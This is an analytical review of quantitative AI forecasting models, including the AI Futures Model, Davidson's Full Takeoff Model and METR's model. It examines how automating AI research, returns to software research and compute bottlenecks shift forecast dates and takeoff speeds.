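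Simple arithmetic suggests that the faster doubling time accounted for most of the change in Kokotajlo's median. A horizon of three years is 12.3 doublings away from one of 70 minutes, so the faster doubling time alone saves over 18 months if doublings are steady. The lower requirement saves about six more months. His median moved by less than the two savings combined, as expected from a model in which later doublings are easier.

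In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues added two alternatives to extrapolating horizons, one that extrapolates coding uplift, as in the three-parameter formula, and one that extrapolates AI companies' revenue. They objected to horizons mainly because nobody knew which horizon corresponded to AC, or whether any finite horizon did, and because researchers strongly disagreed about how superexponential the trend should be. Coding uplift was their preferred method because they thought the level that corresponds to AC was much less uncertain and the shape of the trend mattered less.

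The AI Futures Project had already tried a simple revenue forecast in December 2025. Leading AI companies then earned about $20 billion a year, and their revenue was growing 4.1-fold annually. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $100 trillion, most of the world's economic output, around the end of 2031. The threshold is again a judgment, but fast growth limits its effect on the date. Lowering the threshold to $10 trillion would bring the date forward by 20 months.

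Each of the three methods estimates the effective compute needed for AC, and the rest of the AI Futures Model turns that estimate into a date. Lifland and colleagues were surprised that all three gave "quite similar" dates, and took this as a somewhat encouraging sign that the forecasts were robust.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were independent. They share the model's assumptions about compute, labour and automated research, so a mistake in any of those would shift all three dates together. They also share data, since Anthropic's systems have recently stood out in task horizons, employees' reports of uplift and revenue growth. The uplift level for AC came partly from the full model, which had previously relied on horizons.

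The same people also chose the uncertain values for each method, and they knew what earlier versions had predicted. A modeller who finds that one method's prediction is far from the others has good reason to re-examine its least certain input. If that input is the horizon required for AC, changing it from three years to one is defensible and moves the date by about half a year. Such adjustments can be honest, but they make the methods agree more than they would if separate teams had chosen the values.

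If three estimates have equally large errors and each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, their average is as accurate as the average of 3 / (1 + 2ρ) independent estimates. That number is 3 when ρ is 0, 1.5 when ρ is 0.5, and about 1.15 when ρ is 0.8. Nobody has measured ρ for these methods, but a value near zero is implausible because the methods share a model and modellers.

The three modellers' own forecasts differ considerably, even though they use the same model and the same three methods. In August 2026, assuming development goes as fast as technically feasible, Kokotajlo's median for AC was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Their 90th percentiles ranged from April 2030 for Kokotajlo to October 2070 for Lifland. This suggests treating the choice of modeller as a separate input in a multiverse analysis.

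## How automating AI research changes the date

Forecasts based on compute or time horizons extend a trend that human researchers mostly produced, but AI now does part of that research. If its share keeps growing, progress should speed up and the milestones should arrive sooner. The size of the effect differs between models. In Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, AI assistance brings the full automation of cognitive work forward by about six years. In an illustrative calculation with METR's much simpler model, it brings the automation of AI research forward by about nine months.

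### The feedback loop

In this loop, more effective compute lets AI do a larger share of research tasks. Researchers hand those tasks to AI, so a company's research output per year rises. The extra research raises software efficiency, S, which raises effective compute, C × S, and AI can then do a still larger share of the tasks.

The third step has diminishing returns, because ideas get harder to find. METR and the AI Futures Project both use an equation from growth economics, the Jones model, and Davidson's model uses a close relative:

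growth rate of S = R × S^(−β)

R is research output per year, and β sets how quickly further improvements get harder. If β were zero, doubling R would permanently double the growth rate. If β is positive, the growth rate jumps at first and then falls back as software efficiency, S, increases. If research output was already growing steadily and AI permanently doubles it, software efficiency ends up 2^(1/β) times what it would otherwise have been, but its growth rate returns to what it was.

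METR lets β range from 0.3 to 1. Doubling research output produces about a 10-fold gain if β is 0.3, a 2.9-fold gain if it is 0.65 and a 2-fold gain if it is 1. At METR's current rate of fivefold growth a year, those gains are worth about 17, 8 and 5 months of progress. To save years, automation therefore has to keep raising research output.

### What the remaining tasks allow

When AI can do some research tasks but not others, the others hold research back. Economists often model this with a function that combines the labour x on each task into total output:

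output = [average of x^ρ over all tasks]^(1/ρ)

The number ρ is negative when tasks cannot easily replace one another. The elasticity of substitution is ε = 1/(1 − ρ). As ρ falls towards minus infinity, ε falls to zero and the tasks become perfect complements, so the scarcest task limits output.

Suppose N people spread themselves evenly over the tasks, which gives an output of N. AI then takes over a share f of the tasks and supplies unlimited labour on them. Since ρ is negative, x^ρ shrinks to zero for those tasks. The people move to the remaining tasks, which now get N/(1 − f) each. The average becomes (1 − f) × (N/(1 − f))^ρ. Raising it to the power 1/ρ and dividing by N gives the largest possible gain in output:

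ceiling = (1 − f)^(1/ρ − 1)

| ρ | ε | f = 50% | f = 90% | f = 99% | f = 90%, nobody moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minus infinity | 0 | 2 | 10 | 100 | 1 |
| −2 | 1/3 | 2.8 | 32 | 1,000 | 3.2 |
| −1 | 1/2 | 4 | 100 | 10,000 | 10 |
| −0.5 | 2/3 | 8 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 |

In the last column, people whose tasks AI takes over stop contributing instead of moving to other work. The ceiling is then (1 − f)^(1/ρ), which at 90% automation is a tenth of the ceiling when people do move. With perfect complements, automation brings no gain if nobody moves.

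The three models use different rows of this table. METR assumes perfect complements, the AI Futures Model uses a ρ of −2 for coding tasks, and Davidson uses −0.5. At 20% automation the choice hardly matters, because the ceilings are 1.25, 1.4 and 1.95, but at 90% they are 10, 32 and 1,000. Evidence from the early stages of automation is therefore little help in choosing ρ for the later ones, and Davidson describes the evidence for his value as only weakly relevant.

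Actual gains will be smaller than the ceilings. AI labour is limited by the compute available to run it, and research also needs compute for experiments, which all three models include in some form.

### Davidson's model of the whole economy

Davidson published the Full Takeoff Model in 2023 in a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. His milestone is the year when AI could readily automate all cognitive tasks. "Readily" means that adopting the AI would be profitable and organisations could adopt it within a year if they made it a priority.

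His best guess, which follows Cotra's biological anchors, is that AI able to perform all cognitive tasks would take 10^36 FLOP to train with 2020 algorithms. He estimates that AI able to perform 20% of those tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, would take 10^32 FLOP. He calls the ratio of the two figures the effective FLOP gap. These estimates put it at 10,000, but he regards anything from 10 to 100,000,000 as plausible. The difference in ability between the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 suggested to him a gap of about 100,000, while the relation between brain size and intelligence in people and animals suggested about 100.

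In the model, investment accelerates once AI can automate 6% of tasks, when Davidson expects companies and governments to "wake up" to AI's potential. (A footnote in the report gives 3%.) The share of the world's AI chips used in the largest training run then roughly triples each year until it reaches a limit, and resources for hardware research grow 17% a year instead of 4%. AI also speeds up software research, hardware research and the economy. Automation therefore raises both factors of effective compute, C and S.

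In the best-guess scenario, going from 20% to 100% automation takes about 12 years if human investment rises but AI doesn't help, and about five years if AI does help. Davidson explains this 2.5-fold difference with a simplified version of the model, in which progress runs at a speed of 1/x, where x is the share of the work left to automate, because people can concentrate on what is left. Going from x = 0.8 to zero then takes 0.8²/2, or 0.32 units of time, which is 2.5 times less than the 0.8 units it would take at a constant speed of 1.

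If training requires 10^36 FLOP, Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy gives 2044 for full automation, while Cotra's method gives 2050 for transformative AI. Davidson estimates that help from AI before full automation brings the date forward by about six years and faster growth in training spending by about two, while other features of his model delay it. The gap between the two forecasts understates the total shift because full automation is a more demanding milestone than transformative AI.

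### Ten thousand runs of one structure

Davidson and Epoch AI, which wrote the code, then ran the model 10,000 times with randomly drawn inputs. They repeated this with a lower distribution for the training requirement. The table shows both sets of results. The takeoff rows give the number of years from 20% to 100% automation and include only runs that reach full automation before 2100.

| Result | 10th percentile | Median | 80th percentile | 90th percentile |
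|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date, median requirement 10^36 | 2029 | 2043 | 2070 | 2100 or later |
| Date, median requirement 10^31 | 2027 | 2033 | 2044 | 2054 |
| Takeoff, median requirement 10^36 | 0.8 years | 2.9 | 7.6 | 12.5 |
| Takeoff, median requirement 10^31 | 0.5 years | 1.7 | 3.9 | 6.1 |

Lowering the median requirement by five orders of magnitude brings the median date forward by almost ten years, or about 23 months per order of magnitude. It also shortens the takeoff, for two reasons. First, the gap between 20% and 100% automation cannot be larger than the gap between today's training runs and full automation. Second, if the requirement is low, companies still use only a small share of the world's chips for training when takeoff begins, so they can increase that share quickly.

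Davidson correlated some of the inputs, for example by linking a high training requirement to a wide gap, and fast growth in software investment to fast growth in hardware investment. He also redrew inputs whenever they implied that AI could already automate over 1% of the economy or 5% of research and development. Redrawing them lowered the median gap from 10,000 to about 2,000. METR assumes that AI could already do 25 to 50% of AI research tasks in January 2026, so an analyst who accepts that range should now reject runs in which the share is still tiny.

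Davidson tested which inputs mattered most by moving each one from its slow value to its fast value and leaving the others alone. The training requirement had the largest effect on the length of takeoff, followed in order by the gap, the loss of efficiency when many researchers work in parallel, the returns to software research, how much easier research is to automate than other work, and the strength of the bottleneck from unautomated tasks. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* calls this analysis "superficial", and changing one input at a time can miss interactions between inputs. The ranking is for takeoff and may differ for dates. For instance, a narrower gap makes takeoff faster but full automation later, because useful AI arrives too late to help much.

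### The schedule hidden in the code

Users of the model can set the requirement for 100% automation and the gap between that and the requirement for 20% automation. The code calculates the requirements for all other levels of automation from those two numbers, and one critic found that this method has odd consequences.

Let T be the requirement for 100% automation, G the gap, and u the seventh root of G. The code sets the requirement for 50% automation at T/u^4, for 20% at T/u^7, for 10% at T/u^8.5 and for 5% at T/u^9.5. Suppose someone raises their estimate for the hardest tasks from 10^36 to 10^39 FLOP but still thinks 10^32 is enough for 20% of tasks. The gap becomes 10^7, and u rises from about 3.7 to 10. The requirements for automating less than 20% of tasks then fall, because the code spaces all the levels by powers of u.

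The critic wrote an alternative schedule that sets the requirement for each level below 20% as a fixed fraction of the 20% requirement. It matches Davidson's schedule for his best-guess inputs but differs when the inputs change. The table gives the requirements in both versions as powers of ten.

| Share of tasks | Best guess, both schedules | T = 10^39, Davidson's schedule | T = 10^39, critic's schedule |
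|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30.6 | 29.5 | 30.6 |
| 6% (investment accelerates) | 30.7 | 29.7 | 30.7 |
| 10% | 31.1 | 30.5 | 31.1 |
| 20% | 32.0 | 32.0 | 32.0 |
| 50% | 33.7 | 35.0 | 36.7 |
| 100% | 36.0 | 39.0 | 39.0 |

Under Davidson's schedule, assuming that the hardest tasks are harder lowers the compute needed for the investment jump almost tenfold, so the jump comes about 2.5 years earlier. Under the critic's schedule, the compute needed for the jump does not change. The takeoff from 20% to 100% lasts 11 years under the critic's schedule and about 8.6 years under Davidson's, although some of that difference must come from the 50% level, which needs about 50 times as much compute under the critic's formula.

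The opposite problem arises if a trick would take AI from 20% to 100% automation with almost no extra compute, so that T is also about 10^32. Davidson's schedule then bunches all the levels together near 10^32 and delays the investment jump by three years. Full automation therefore comes only a little over a year earlier than in the best-guess scenario, compared with 3.4 years under the critic's schedule.

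The critic credits Davidson, who commented on a draft of the critique, with the argument that if tasks are close together in difficulty above the 20% level, they are probably close together below it too. That is a reasonable default, but Davidson's report gives a reason to doubt it. He wrote there that the gap from about 1% to 20% was probably at least as large as the gap from 20% to 100%, although in his best-guess schedule it is less than half as large on a logarithmic scale. When the critic adjusted the alternative schedule to fit that view, full automation came a little over two years earlier.

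Sampling T and G at random would not have shown any of this, because every draw uses the same formula. A multiverse analysis should treat the schedule as a structural choice with at least these two options.

The critic's other objection is that people vary some inputs separately when they may move together in the world. Davidson had concluded that, for a fixed training requirement, a slower takeoff means earlier full automation. This follows in the model if only the gap changes, because a wider gap brings useful AI sooner. But if takeoff is slow because organisations find it hard to fit AI into their work, the same difficulty could make it harder for AI labour to compensate for scarce human labour and stop companies from getting better results by letting AI think for longer. When the critic widened the gap to 10^7, lowered ρ in research from −0.5 to −1.25 and removed the option of longer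 thinking, takeoff was slower and full automation came later.

Davidson's 10,000 runs partly address this objection because they include correlations. But he did not think those correlations were well measured, and he suspected he had made them too strong. Someone who moves one slider at a time on the model's website gets no correlations.

### The AI Futures Model up to the Superhuman AI Researcher

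The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model leaves out the wider economy and represents a single AI company in more detail. It takes the growth of the company's compute and human workforce as inputs. Fixed shares of the compute go to training, experiments and running AI coders.

The model's first stage ends with the Automated Coder, and the model uses the time-horizon trend to estimate how much effective compute this milestone requires. Before then, the share of coding tasks that AI can do rises along an S-curve, which the modellers fit to their estimate of present uplift. The model combines human and AI work into total coding labour, using a substitution parameter ρ of −2 between tasks. It then takes roughly the square root of that labour, because a hundred coders working in parallel do not finish a project a hundred times faster than one. At 90% automation, the 32-fold ceiling on coding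 labour therefore becomes a speed-up of at most 5.6 times.

Faster coding does not speed up research by the same amount, because researchers also need compute to run their experiments. The model combines coding labour and experiment compute as mild complements, with a ρ of about −0.15. One of its least certain inputs is how much research could speed up with unlimited coding labour and fixed compute, with a 90% interval from 2-fold to 201-fold. Even if everyone agreed on when coding would be automated, automating it could therefore speed up research modestly or transform its pace.

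The second stage, from the Automated Coder to the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), adds research taste. The model assumes that researchers at the 99.9th percentile get 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher. AI's taste improves with effective compute, and AI replaces each researcher it surpasses. The company's taste is the average after these replacements, so it rises slowly while AI replaces the weakest researchers and faster once AI overtakes most of them. Under the model's lognormal distribution of human taste, the average researcher is about 1.09 times as good as the median. At SAR, when the whole company has the taste of its top researcher, the improvement in taste alone makes research output about 3.4 times as high.

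How long this stage lasts depends on how much automated coding helps, how good AI's taste already is when coding is automated, and how fast that taste improves. With Kokotajlo's December 2025 values, SAR arrived about a year after the Automated Coder.

In the project's own sensitivity analysis, the date of the Automated Coder depends most on how superexponential the horizon trend is, but also heavily on the present doubling time and the horizon required for the milestone. All three inputs determine how much effective compute the milestone needs, and none describes the feedback from automated research. The effect of the trend's shape also depends on the other values. With steady doublings, the Automated Coder arrived in 2034 with Kokotajlo's values, but in 2042 when one visitor to the model's website tried the same setting.

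### Where five years came from

The project's change of model in 2025 shows how much the treatment of automation can matter. With Lifland's median values and superexponential growth, the move from the *AI 2027* model to the AI Futures Model delayed the superhuman coder by five years, to December 2031. The AI Futures Project divided the delay among four causes:

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
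| Less help from AI before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for the horizon trend | 1 year |
| Slower growth of compute and the human workforce | 1 year |
| Experiment compute added as an input to research | 1 year |

The first cause has two parts. The older model accidentally left out diminishing returns, so if AI doubled the speed of research, software efficiency grew twice as fast forever. It also overestimated how much AI would speed up research in the years before the milestone. Part of that overestimate came from the bug in the code that critics had helped to uncover, and the rest came from a more optimistic interpolation of the uplift between the present and the superhuman coder.

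At least three of the five years came from changes to the model's equations. Because the changes interact, making them in a different order could somewhat alter how many years are attributed to each. But the AI Futures Project also reports that improvements to the model changed its forecasters' views more than new evidence did.

The new model gives a 9% chance that a superhuman coder arrives before the old model's median. More runs of the old model would not have revealed the problem. Lifland had allowed for this kind of error with a personal median of 2030 at the time of *AI 2027*, though another version of the model gave December 2028. By December 2025, he thought 2030 had been the better forecast.

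### METR's model with eight parameters

Thomas Kwa of METR wanted a model that people could understand more easily than the AI Futures Model, which has 33 parameters. His has eight and consists of two equations:

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1 − β)

f = σ( v · [log(C × S) − log E] )

S′ is the yearly increase in software efficiency and L is human labour. The second equation is the S-curve that turns effective compute into f, the automated share of research tasks, which is one half when effective compute equals E. L/(1 − f) is the upper limit when tasks are perfect complements, where AI does its tasks so fast that they never cause delays and people work only on the rest. The exponents α and ζ set how strongly labour and compute raise research output.

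METR assumes that α + ζ is between 0.8 and 1, and that labour accounts for 12 to 35% of that total. METR also assumes that the human workforce doubles every year until 2029 and then grows 10% a year, and that AI could do 25 to 50% of research tasks in January 2026. Kwa's note gives the model's median as mid-2032 in one place and late 2032 in another.

The feedback is weak in this model because the exponent on labour is only about 0.1 to 0.35. Tenfold more labour on the remaining tasks therefore raises research output by a factor of only 1.2 to 2.2. At 99% automation, each remaining task gets 100 times as much human labour as it would without AI, but output is only 1.6 to 5 times higher.

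As an illustration, solving the equations with every input in the middle of its range gives 99% automation in early 2033, close to METR's median. If AI's contribution to research stays at its January 2026 level, the date moves to late 2033. The growth in automation after that month therefore brings the date forward by about nine months, or about eight if β is 0.3 or 1.

Davidson's model gives about six years for several reasons. In his model, automation also improves chips and enlarges the economy, while METR's takes the growth of compute as given. His model also lets AI labour compensate for scarce human labour much more easily than METR's does. His baseline is slower too, because he expected human effort to double software efficiency only about every two years. A given proportional speed-up saves more years when the wait is long, and the wait in METR's model is shorter because effective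 compute is already growing 13-fold a year when the model starts.

When METR varied one input at a time, β and 1/v had the largest effects. The share of labour in research mattered little, because compute and automated labour both grow quickly. The illustrative grid below varies β and 1/v together across METR's full ranges, again with the other inputs at the middle of their ranges.

| Slowness of automation, 1/v | β = 0.3 | β = 0.65 | β = 1 |
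|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | early 2028 | late 2028 | late 2029 |
| 2.85 | early 2030 | early 2033 | mid-2035 |
| 4.2 | late 2032 | early 2038 | spring 2042 |

The speed of automation accounts for about 65% of the variance in these nine dates, β for 26% and their interaction for the other 9%. Raising β from 0.3 to 1 delays the date by less than two years if automation is quick and by more than nine if it is slow, because diminishing returns then have more time to accumulate before automation reaches 99%.

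### The claim about 2036

From his experiments with this model and variations on the AI Futures Model, Kwa inferred that "any reasonable timelines model" will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless there is a deliberate slowdown or progress stalls. A stall here means roughly that growth in compute and human labour slows around 2030 and companies find no new way to use their resources.

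Kwa concluded that a date after 2036 requires both slow automation and strongly diminishing returns. His main support is an analysis that varies one parameter at a time. In it, the median stays before 2036 unless 1/v, the slowness of automation, is above 3.6, and it is only 2034 if β, which sets how strongly returns diminish, is 0.9. But by these figures a 1/v above 3.6 is enough on its own, and METR's range extends to 4.2. If METR's triangular distribution peaks in the middle of the range, the chance of a value above 3.6 is about 10%. Kwa notes that another researcher, David Rein, prefers a range of 2.1 to 4.2, which would raise the chance to about 16%. In the grid, two of the nine dates fall after 2036, and one of them uses the middle value of β. Two in nine is not a probability, because METR considers the ends of its ranges unlikely.

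The exception for a wall also removes some ordinary uncertainty. METR assumes that compute growth slows only gradually after 2030. If growth instead fell to 1.25-fold a year in 2030 and stayed there, the middle values would give 99% automation in spring 2036 instead of early 2033. A shortage of chips, power or money could cause such a slowdown even if AI research didn't run out of ideas. Forecasters who think this fairly likely should include it in their distribution of dates.

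The milestones do not match either, because SAR would do all the research, whereas AI in METR's model never does. Treating 99% automation as SAR assumes that none of the remaining 1% of tasks would take AI much longer to learn. But choosing which research directions to pursue might be one of those tasks, and AI might take much longer to learn it.

Other models support the claim better for medians than for whole distributions. Davidson's original median was 2043, but according to the AI Futures Project, recent data on compute and algorithms move his model's median to the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE gives 2034. With Lifland's December 2025 values, however, the AI Futures Model's 90th percentile for the Automated Coder, which comes before SAR, was 2062. More than a tenth of those runs therefore contradict the claim, unless one considers their inputs unreasonable. A member of the AI Futures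 Project told Kwa that the probability his model gave to 99% automation before 2040 seemed implausibly high, and Kwa agreed that his overall views were more uncertain than the model's results.

Kwa also argued that data on uplift would soon rule out the slowest cases. In his model, an uplift of 1.6 means that AI can do 37.5% of the tasks, since 1/(1 − 0.375) = 1.6. Suppose that uplift was 1.6 at the start of 2026 and that AI could do at most 20% of the tasks a year earlier. The S-curve must then be fairly steep. If f is the share of tasks AI can do, the curve becomes a straight line when plotted as log(f/(1 − f)). On that scale, AI gained at least 0.88 units during the year and had 5.1 left to reach 99%. At that pace, it would reach 99% by late 2031.

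This check is useful, but it depends on two shares that nobody has measured well. If AI could do 30% of the tasks at the start of 2025, the same calculation gives 2041. Kwa took the 1.6 from the AI Futures Project's website, and the project replied that the figure was out of date and should have been 1.8. With a share of 20% in 2025, that correction alone moves the date from late 2031 to early 2030.

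## How fast progress runs after AI research is automated

Once AI does all AI research, the length of takeoff depends largely on whether progress keeps accelerating without more chips. If it does, many years of progress could fit into one or two. If it doesn't, the initial burst fades and further progress has to wait for hardware. Published estimates of the parameter that determines which happens fall on both sides of the threshold.

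### When progress accelerates by itself

Suppose a company has a fixed stock of chips and AI does all its research. When software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But ideas get harder to find, so the next doubling takes more research than the last. Progress accelerates only if each doubling takes less than twice as much research as the one before.

The returns to research, r, are the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles once. In the Jones model, r is 1/β. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, and twice as many researchers work on it. The ratio of successive doubling times is therefore:

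b = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is above 1, b is below 1 and each doubling takes less time than the last. If parallel researchers duplicate some of each other's work, b moves closer to 1, but doublings still get shorter only when r, adjusted for the duplication, is above 1.

Suppose the first doubling takes six months. The first ten doublings, a gain of about a thousandfold, take 19 months if b is 0.7 (r is about 2.1), 5 years if b is 1 (r is 1) and 13 years if b is 1.2 (r is about 0.8). The next ten would take 17 days if b is 0.7 and 80 years if b is 1.2. A modest change in r can therefore affect whether progress speeds up or slows down, as well as when it reaches a given level.

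With b below 1, the formula allows infinitely many doublings in a finite time, so a modeller must also set a limit on software improvement. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a paper for the research organisation Forethought, based their limit partly on interviews about how far AI could surpass the brain's efficiency. One of the two later agreed with a critic that the uncertainty was "way bigger" than the range they had simulated, and that a wider range would make really dramatic explosions more likely. When b is well below 1, the limit greatly affects how far progress goes but barely affects how long it takes.

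### Estimates of the returns to software research

Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research input. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, concluded from such comparisons that feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, written for Epoch AI, measured research input by the number of papers published in each field. An earlier study by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho examined computer chess.

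*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects these estimates and adds a new one. The last column below illustrates how long ten doublings would take at the central estimate if the first took six months and chips were held fixed.

| Estimate | Evidence | Central r | Range | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Efficiency growth in several fields | none given | 1 to 4 | 1.2 to 5 years |
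| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | 3.1 years |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | 10 years |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | 2.9 years |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | 1.7 years |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 4.1 years |

Most of the central estimates of r are above 1, but most of the ranges include values below it. The data are also weak. Counting papers on language models leaves out ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, which came from computer vision. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second measure of research input, based on OpenAI's compute spending and staff numbers. On a logarithmic scale, compute grew by about 1.3 a year, staff by 0.85 and software efficiency by 1.1. With two thirds of the weight on compute,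 r is about 0.96.

Switching from papers to company inputs lowers r for language models from well above the threshold to just below it, and lengthens the time for the ten doublings from under two years to almost six. Company inputs have the opposite fault to papers, because they leave out academic research that the company uses. Ho and Whitfill think academic inputs have probably grown more slowly than those of AI companies, so including them would raise r again.

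Tadepalli separates two kinds of progress that other estimates combine. Efficiency is how much research a chip can do on tasks that AI can already perform, and capability is the share of research tasks that AI can perform at all. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still have to do hold up research, and if only capability improves, a fixed amount of AI labour has to cover more tasks. Self-sustaining acceleration requires returns above 1 on both.

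Tadepalli combines the growth of METR's time horizons with the distribution of task lengths to estimate returns of 3.45 for capability, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22. Efficiency is more likely to be the obstacle, with returns of 1.07. Both returns exceed 1 in 49% of 200,000 random draws, though Tadepalli warns against reading this share as a probability. In the model, AI can never do every research task. If it could, only the returns for efficiency would need to exceed 1, which they do in 56% of draws.

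The growth rate of efficiency alone accounts for 45% of the variance in whether a draw accelerates. The five other inputs together account for 24%, and the remaining 31% comes from their interactions with efficiency growth. None of the draws in the slowest fifth of efficiency growth accelerate, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

Tadepalli's figure for efficiency growth pools four estimates that disagree widely. Dividing each by the baseline growth in research staff, about 2.4-fold a year, shows what r would be if only that estimate were right:

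| Source of the estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Prices for running open models at a fixed test score | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
| Compute needed to train language models | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
| Compute needed for image classification | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| Only gains that do not depend on scale | 1.09-fold | 0.10 |

The last row comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older kinds of model with and without individual innovations. They attributed most of the efficiency gained from 2012 to 2023 to changes that help more in larger training runs. If that pattern holds, a company with a fixed supply of chips may find better algorithms but be unable to benefit fully from them. This problem is built into estimates of r from past data, because training compute was growing throughout that period.

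Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI already helps research enough for progress to sustain its own acceleration. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research input both triple each year, so r is 1. They estimate that progress would then sustain its own acceleration only if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by about 15%.

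Anthropic's models gained 16 points from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.8. Even if researchers went from no uplift to the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's employees reported, the uplift grew by only about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough but is getting stronger.

Their conclusion also depends on the estimate of algorithmic progress. They list another estimate, of tenfold growth a year for all parts of AI development. If research input still tripled, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to roughly 7% per point. A fourfold uplift would then be enough, but a twofold uplift, about 4% per point, would still fall short. These calculations are illustrative, but both inputs are within the range of published values.

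### Whether experiments hold research back

Most of these estimates assume that doubling the number of AI researchers doubles research. But researchers also need chips to run experiments. If the number of chips is fixed, millions of AI researchers could spend most of their time waiting for results.

The importance of this depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between experiment compute and research labour. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derived the conditions for an explosion when AI can fully replace human researchers and only software improves:

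| Compute and labour | Condition |
|---|---|
| Substitutes (σ above 1) | r is above 1 |
| In between (σ equal to 1) | r times labour's share of research spending is above 1 |
| Complements (σ below 1) | Ideas get easier to find as software improves |

Whitfill and Wu consider the last condition fairly implausible because it would allow an explosion even with a constant number of human researchers. In the middle case, the result depends on how much of the research budget goes to compute. Ho and Whitfill put that share at about two thirds, so r would have to be above 3. Equivalently, r can be divided by three and compared with 1, which reduces their own estimates to 0.63 for language models and 0.42 for vision. The choice of σ can therefore matter more than the disagreement about r.

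Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If compute and researchers are good substitutes, the companies should have used far more compute per researcher as a result. They did so across 27 company-years of data, and the estimate of σ was 2.58.

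Whitfill and Wu then assumed instead that researchers need experiments close to the size of the newest models, so what matters is how many of these a company can afford. Such experiments became more expensive as models grew, even though each unit of computation became cheaper. With the same data, the estimate of σ was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without more large experiments.

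We can't tell from the data which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was one third of training compute at every company in every year. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Epoch AI has since estimated that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development compute for experiments and 10% for final training runs. A constant error in the ratio would not affect σ, but if the ratio changed over the decade, both estimates could be wrong.

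One reply to the bottleneck argument is that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. When efficiency doubles, a company can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on the same chips. Because both inputs to research double, progress accelerates if r is above 1, whatever the value of σ. But this fails if experiments must be nearly as powerful as the newest models. Better software makes those models more powerful too, so the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run stays the same. The disagreement is partly about whether researchers can use small experiments to predict what will work at full scale.

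Past growth in research inputs is another argument against a strict bottleneck. Compute for AI experiments has grown by around eight orders of magnitude since 2012, and human research labour by perhaps three or four. If neither could replace the other, labour should by now be so scarce relative to compute that extra chips would be almost worthless, yet companies keep buying them. This is a good reason to doubt strong complementarity between labour and raw compute, but it is weaker evidence about near-frontier experiments, because their number has changed much less.

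Even if compute eventually stops the acceleration, progress could first become very fast. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson considers a case where σ is about 0.83 (a substitution parameter ρ of −0.2). Unlimited AI labour would then speed up software progress about 30-fold. With compute and labour weighted equally, the maximum speed-up is 2^(−1/ρ), so it would be about 6-fold for a ρ of −0.4 and 1,000-fold for a ρ of −0.1.

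All three cases count as complements and fail the long-run test for an explosion. A sixfold limit would still allow a strong burst of progress, and a thousandfold limit might never matter in practice because software could reach its own limits first. Epoch AI, which has used the bottleneck argument, wrote that it knew of no good estimate of this parameter.

Experiments could narrow the range. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much they discover. They also suggest testing how often methods that work in small training runs work in large ones. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper option, surveying research managers on how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

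### Takeoff in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model includes experiment compute as a mild bottleneck. Its fastest takeoffs come mostly from better research taste, because a company that chooses better experiments gets more from the same chips. If m is the number of times the value of AI's taste doubles with each doubling of effective compute, then taste alone gives:

b = 2^(β/m − 1)

Here b is the ratio of each doubling time to the previous one for the research speed-up, rather than for software efficiency. With Lifland's median values from December 2025, β is 0.315 and m is 0.248, so b is 1.2 and each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before. If AI's taste improved 27% faster with effective compute, b would be 1.

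Two modellers could agree on how quickly ideas get harder to find and still disagree about whether progress accelerates, because they chose different mechanisms. A β of 0.315 corresponds to an r of about 3.2, near the top of the published ranges. If every doubling of software efficiency also doubled research, b would be about 0.62. In the model, however, better taste raises research by only a quarter of a doubling.

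Lifland's uncertainty covers both outcomes, with b below 1 in 38% of his runs and below 0.7 in 17%. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) follows the Automated Coder (AC) within one year in 26% of runs and within three years in 43%. These periods start before AI can do all the research, so they include the time needed to automate research taste.

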